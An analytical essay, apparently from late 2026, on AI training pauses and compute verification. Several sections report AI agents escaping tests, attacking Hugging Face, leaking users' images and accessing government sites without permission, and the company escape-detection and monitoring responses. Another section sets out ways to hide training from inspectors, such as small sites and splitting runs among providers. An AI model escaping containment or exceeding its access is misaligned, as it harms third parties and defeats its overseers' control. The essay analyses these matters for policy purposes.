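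| | 1% of the end-2025 stock | 1% after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden H100 equivalents | 160,000 | 1.6 million |
| Largest run in 100 days | 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Time for a run the size of Grok 4's | 103 days | 10 days |
| Hidden sites needed, at 10,000 each | 16 | 160 |

An inspection system that finds 99% of the chips gives less assurance in the second case, because the missing 1% could train a model the size of Grok 4 in less than two weeks.

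Gan's equations give a rough idea of how fast a secret project could do research once AI has automated software engineering. Suppose the project has 1% of the leading country's compute, uses all of it for research, gets no more chips and has nobody ahead to learn from. The leader would normally use half its compute for research, so the project has 2% as much research compute. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the project starts at 14% of the leader's normal speed. It would need about ten years to make the progress the leader would have made in its first year. If the project started with 1% of a stock ten times as large, the same progress would take a little over three years.

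If 160,000 chips, or 1% of the total, are hidden, their share stays at 1% as the total grows only if 1% of new chips are hidden too. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the same 160,000 would be only 0.1% of the total after tenfold growth. Factory records are therefore especially valuable in a long pause, because they keep the hidden stock from growing even if inspectors never find it.

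The second case might also be harder to hide, because a country would need 160 secret sites instead of 16, and many more people would know about them. It could use smaller sites to avoid detection by satellites, but then it would need even more of them.

### What large sites can't reveal

Better algorithms make small sites more dangerous by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls threefold each year, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. By then it could fit in a data center too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect searches for hidden sites to fail before efforts to track new chips or monitor declared sites.

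A developer could also spread training across several sites. Slow connections between sites make this inefficient, but researchers are working on methods that need less communication. In the cloud, a developer could split a run among several providers so that none of them saw enough of it to report. Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist (2025), who argue that such splitting is detectable, but add that detection depends on whether each provider can recognize training on its own chips.

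Chips sold without good records could supply either kind of project. Whistleblowers, purchase records and interviews with researchers might expose such a project, but a small site has fewer employees who could report it, and its smaller equipment purchases are less likely to be noticed.

### Which pauses do large sites help to verify?

Large data centers help most when a pause requires switching the chips off. A running gigawatt data center gives off an enormous amount of heat, and an inspector can cut power to the whole building from one place. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the fallback if inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing.

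Construction bans are easy to verify with satellite images. A cap on total compute is harder to verify, because owners can upgrade their chips without changing the outside of the building. Inspectors would need access to the building or reliable records of chip deliveries.

Whether large data centers make a limit on training runs easier to verify depends on how high the limit is. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 24 days using all of New Carlisle, and the developer would have to stop serving customers from the site during that time. Inspectors could hardly miss this. But a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most MIRI's draft allows, would take less than five days on 1% of the site's chips. Under a limit that low, a large site is a good place to hide a forbidden run, and inspectors would have to monitor the chips individually.

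Compute floors need even closer inspection, because auditors must know how much of the work is for real customers. Large data centers help least in verifying a halt to capability research. A single H100 could run the original transformer experiments in little more than a day, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to find similar research.

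## Did the buildout of 2024 to 2026 make a pause less feasible?

The buildout has probably made a long pause harder, but it didn't prevent short ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None did. By the end of 2025 OpenAI's chips drew nearly ten times as much power as they had two years earlier, yet in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training. The companies chose what to halt and when to restart, and they acted mostly after their AI models had broken into other organizations' computers. Their pauses are therefore weak evidence about a long halt imposed by a government.

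### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet through their tools. It then reviewed this work piece by piece and let some of it resume under tighter controls.

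OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted on August 28 and that some small experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

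OpenAI hasn't fully said how it used the freed chips. It moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first. It also began using more compute to monitor its models for unauthorized behavior, which adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. The company says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for two weeks would waste about $88 million at October's rental prices, and newer chips would cost more.

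A wider pause began around September 20. It covered all training, evaluation and tool-using inference on OpenAI's "most capable models", according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report, describes the incidents behind the pause. During a training task, an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents had also accessed government websites without permission.

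It is unclear how the September pause ended, or whether it has fully ended. The Los Angeles Times' report that OpenAI had resumed training came out before this pause and refers to the earlier one. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no end date. Webtekno still described the pause's status as unclear the next day.

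OpenAI could have found another use for the chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much compute. Chips freed from training might have eased that shortage, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it used them for that.

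### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic first slowed some of its work in April, before the summer's incidents. It was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them, so for about a month it froze all changes to the environments it used for its main models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers found problems in more than 10% of these environments. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic doesn't say that it stopped training.

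Anthropic paused some training in August after discovering that its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. The pause covered higher-risk training environments for unreleased models and lasted several weeks while the company built a program to detect and block escape attempts. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some of the riskiest environments were still waiting for a person to review them. Anthropic hasn't disclosed what it did with the compute in the meantime.

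On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's latest delay, which moves the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if its security and safety work isn't far enough along by January. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

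Smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei expects them to make up some but not all of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues.

Anthropic has said much more about where its staff went than about where its compute went. In September it disclosed that about 6% of its research and development compute had recently gone to safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, which cites the Washington Post. No later figure shows whether the delay raised that share.

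Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market prospectus on October 26. Tech Trenches believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

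### Did progress catch up?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after restarting its large run. The restarted run was for future versions of Astra and played no part in the release, so the release doesn't show that OpenAI recovered quickly. The release of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at about the same time doesn't show a quick recovery either. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post, argues that the company had probably finished training the model well before then and had spent the last few weeks preparing it for release.

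Astra's successor might have been a better test. But OpenAI dropped its planned release in late September after the model did worse on safety tests, according to the Wall Street Journal, cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

OpenAI has since published a history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The history doesn't help much in judging the August pause, because OpenAI measures perplexity after pre-training, while the pause stopped reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without changing that measurement.

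Anthropic kept releasing models much as before. Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, and new versions of Fable and Mythos followed on November 9. The pre-training delay can't show up in a released model until Anthropic has trained the model it postponed.

The pauses were also too short to create much of an overhang. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 5% in two weeks and 17% in six weeks. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, training with 17% more compute would increase the length of tasks a model can handle by less than 10%. Such a small change would be hard to notice in a year when AI was improving unusually fast. METR found in November that help from AI was nearly doubling the rate at which Anthropic's models improved.

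### Calls to slow the whole field

In July 2026 about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, the signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies, and some were chief scientists or co-founders.

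The employees asked for a way to slow down later, which committed their employers to much less than the immediate halt the 2023 letter demanded. But their statement shows that support for slowing down had reached senior people at the companies that would have to do it.

Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposes that each frontier company give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He says that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

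Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. The 2023 models couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Today's models can, so he thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument for pausing later, though Amodei heads a company that would have had to stop in 2023.

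Altman supported Amodei's proposal and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. According to Siddiqui, he had already discussed a possible joint pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported it. So did Elon Musk, who added that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

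Musk's distinction matters for data centers because withholding a finished model delays its revenue but frees none of the chips used for training. In its longest known delay of 2026, Anthropic withheld the finished Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

Neither government welcomed the proposal. Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted the United States to win. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the idea an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments did agree later in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House also endorsed steps similar to embedded evaluators in a voluntary accord with AI companies, but neither measure limits training.

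### Commitments since October

In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. This could eventually make company pauses easier to verify, since an evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a training run had started. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators everything an employee can see, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

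Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's version of this rule would last nine months.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on November 22 that developers agree to a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits that could rise as safety methods improve. They didn't say who would enforce the limits. Pachocki acknowledged that developers can't easily compare their perplexity scores because they use different data.

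None of these commitments requires a company to stop training for a fixed period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. OpenAI complains that it makes "consequential safety decisions" without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

### What changed besides compute?

Developers have far more revenue than they did in 2023. When the open letter appeared that year, ChatGPT was four months old and OpenAI had been selling subscriptions to it for less than two months. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for six weeks would cost about $265 million at October's rental prices, less than 4% of the $7.5 billion Anthropic would take in over six weeks at that rate. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion when it went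 public in November.

A developer with that much income can afford a short pause, but it also has more customers to lose. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

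Models have also become much more capable. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the longest tasks its models could manage grew from about an hour and a half to 12 hours in a year. A developer can earn more from such models during a pause, and researchers can learn more by studying them. The models can also do more damage, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in the summer. The extra compute helped make these models possible, so the buildout added to the reasons for a pause as well as making one more expensive.

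Many more developers can now reach the threshold in the 2023 letter. When it was published, only OpenAI had released a model as capable as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier, about 6,600 H100 equivalents could do a run of that size in 100 days. At New Carlisle's cost per chip, that hardware would cost about $330 million, and it could fit in a data center too small for satellites to find reliably. All of New Carlisle could do the same run in about a day.

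A pause at the 2023 threshold would therefore be much harder to enforce today. A pause on models more powerful than today's best would directly affect only a handful of companies, as in 2023, but many other developers could keep catching up in the meantime.

Public opinion is harder to compare. Two thirds of voters in November's midterms said AI would do more harm than good, but the previous midterms took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release. The 2026 pauses also began months before the midterms, so the results can't have caused them.

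### How much did the chips matter?

The 2026 pauses are good evidence against the claim that a company with a huge stock of chips can't afford to stop any training, but they don't show that a six-month halt is as feasible now as it was in 2023. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks could be less than a quarter as long as the pause in the open letter, and its smaller research projects are continuing. By the earlier estimate, six months of the five leading developers' research compute would be worth about $36 billion, though they could recover much of this by using the compute to serve more customers.

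The companies' explanations suggest that competition is a bigger obstacle than the chips. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Anthropic based this decision on what would happen if one developer stopped and others didn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He doesn't mention unused data centers, but as the head of a newly listed company, he has good reason not to raise doubts about its ability to pay for compute.

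Competition and the buildout are partly linked, since developers rent more compute to stay ahead and then need customers to pay for it. A longer delay at Anthropic would test how much those bills matter. The company's payments to SpaceX are due to start in December, so if it extends the delay beyond January, its compute bill will be much larger than it was during its August pause.
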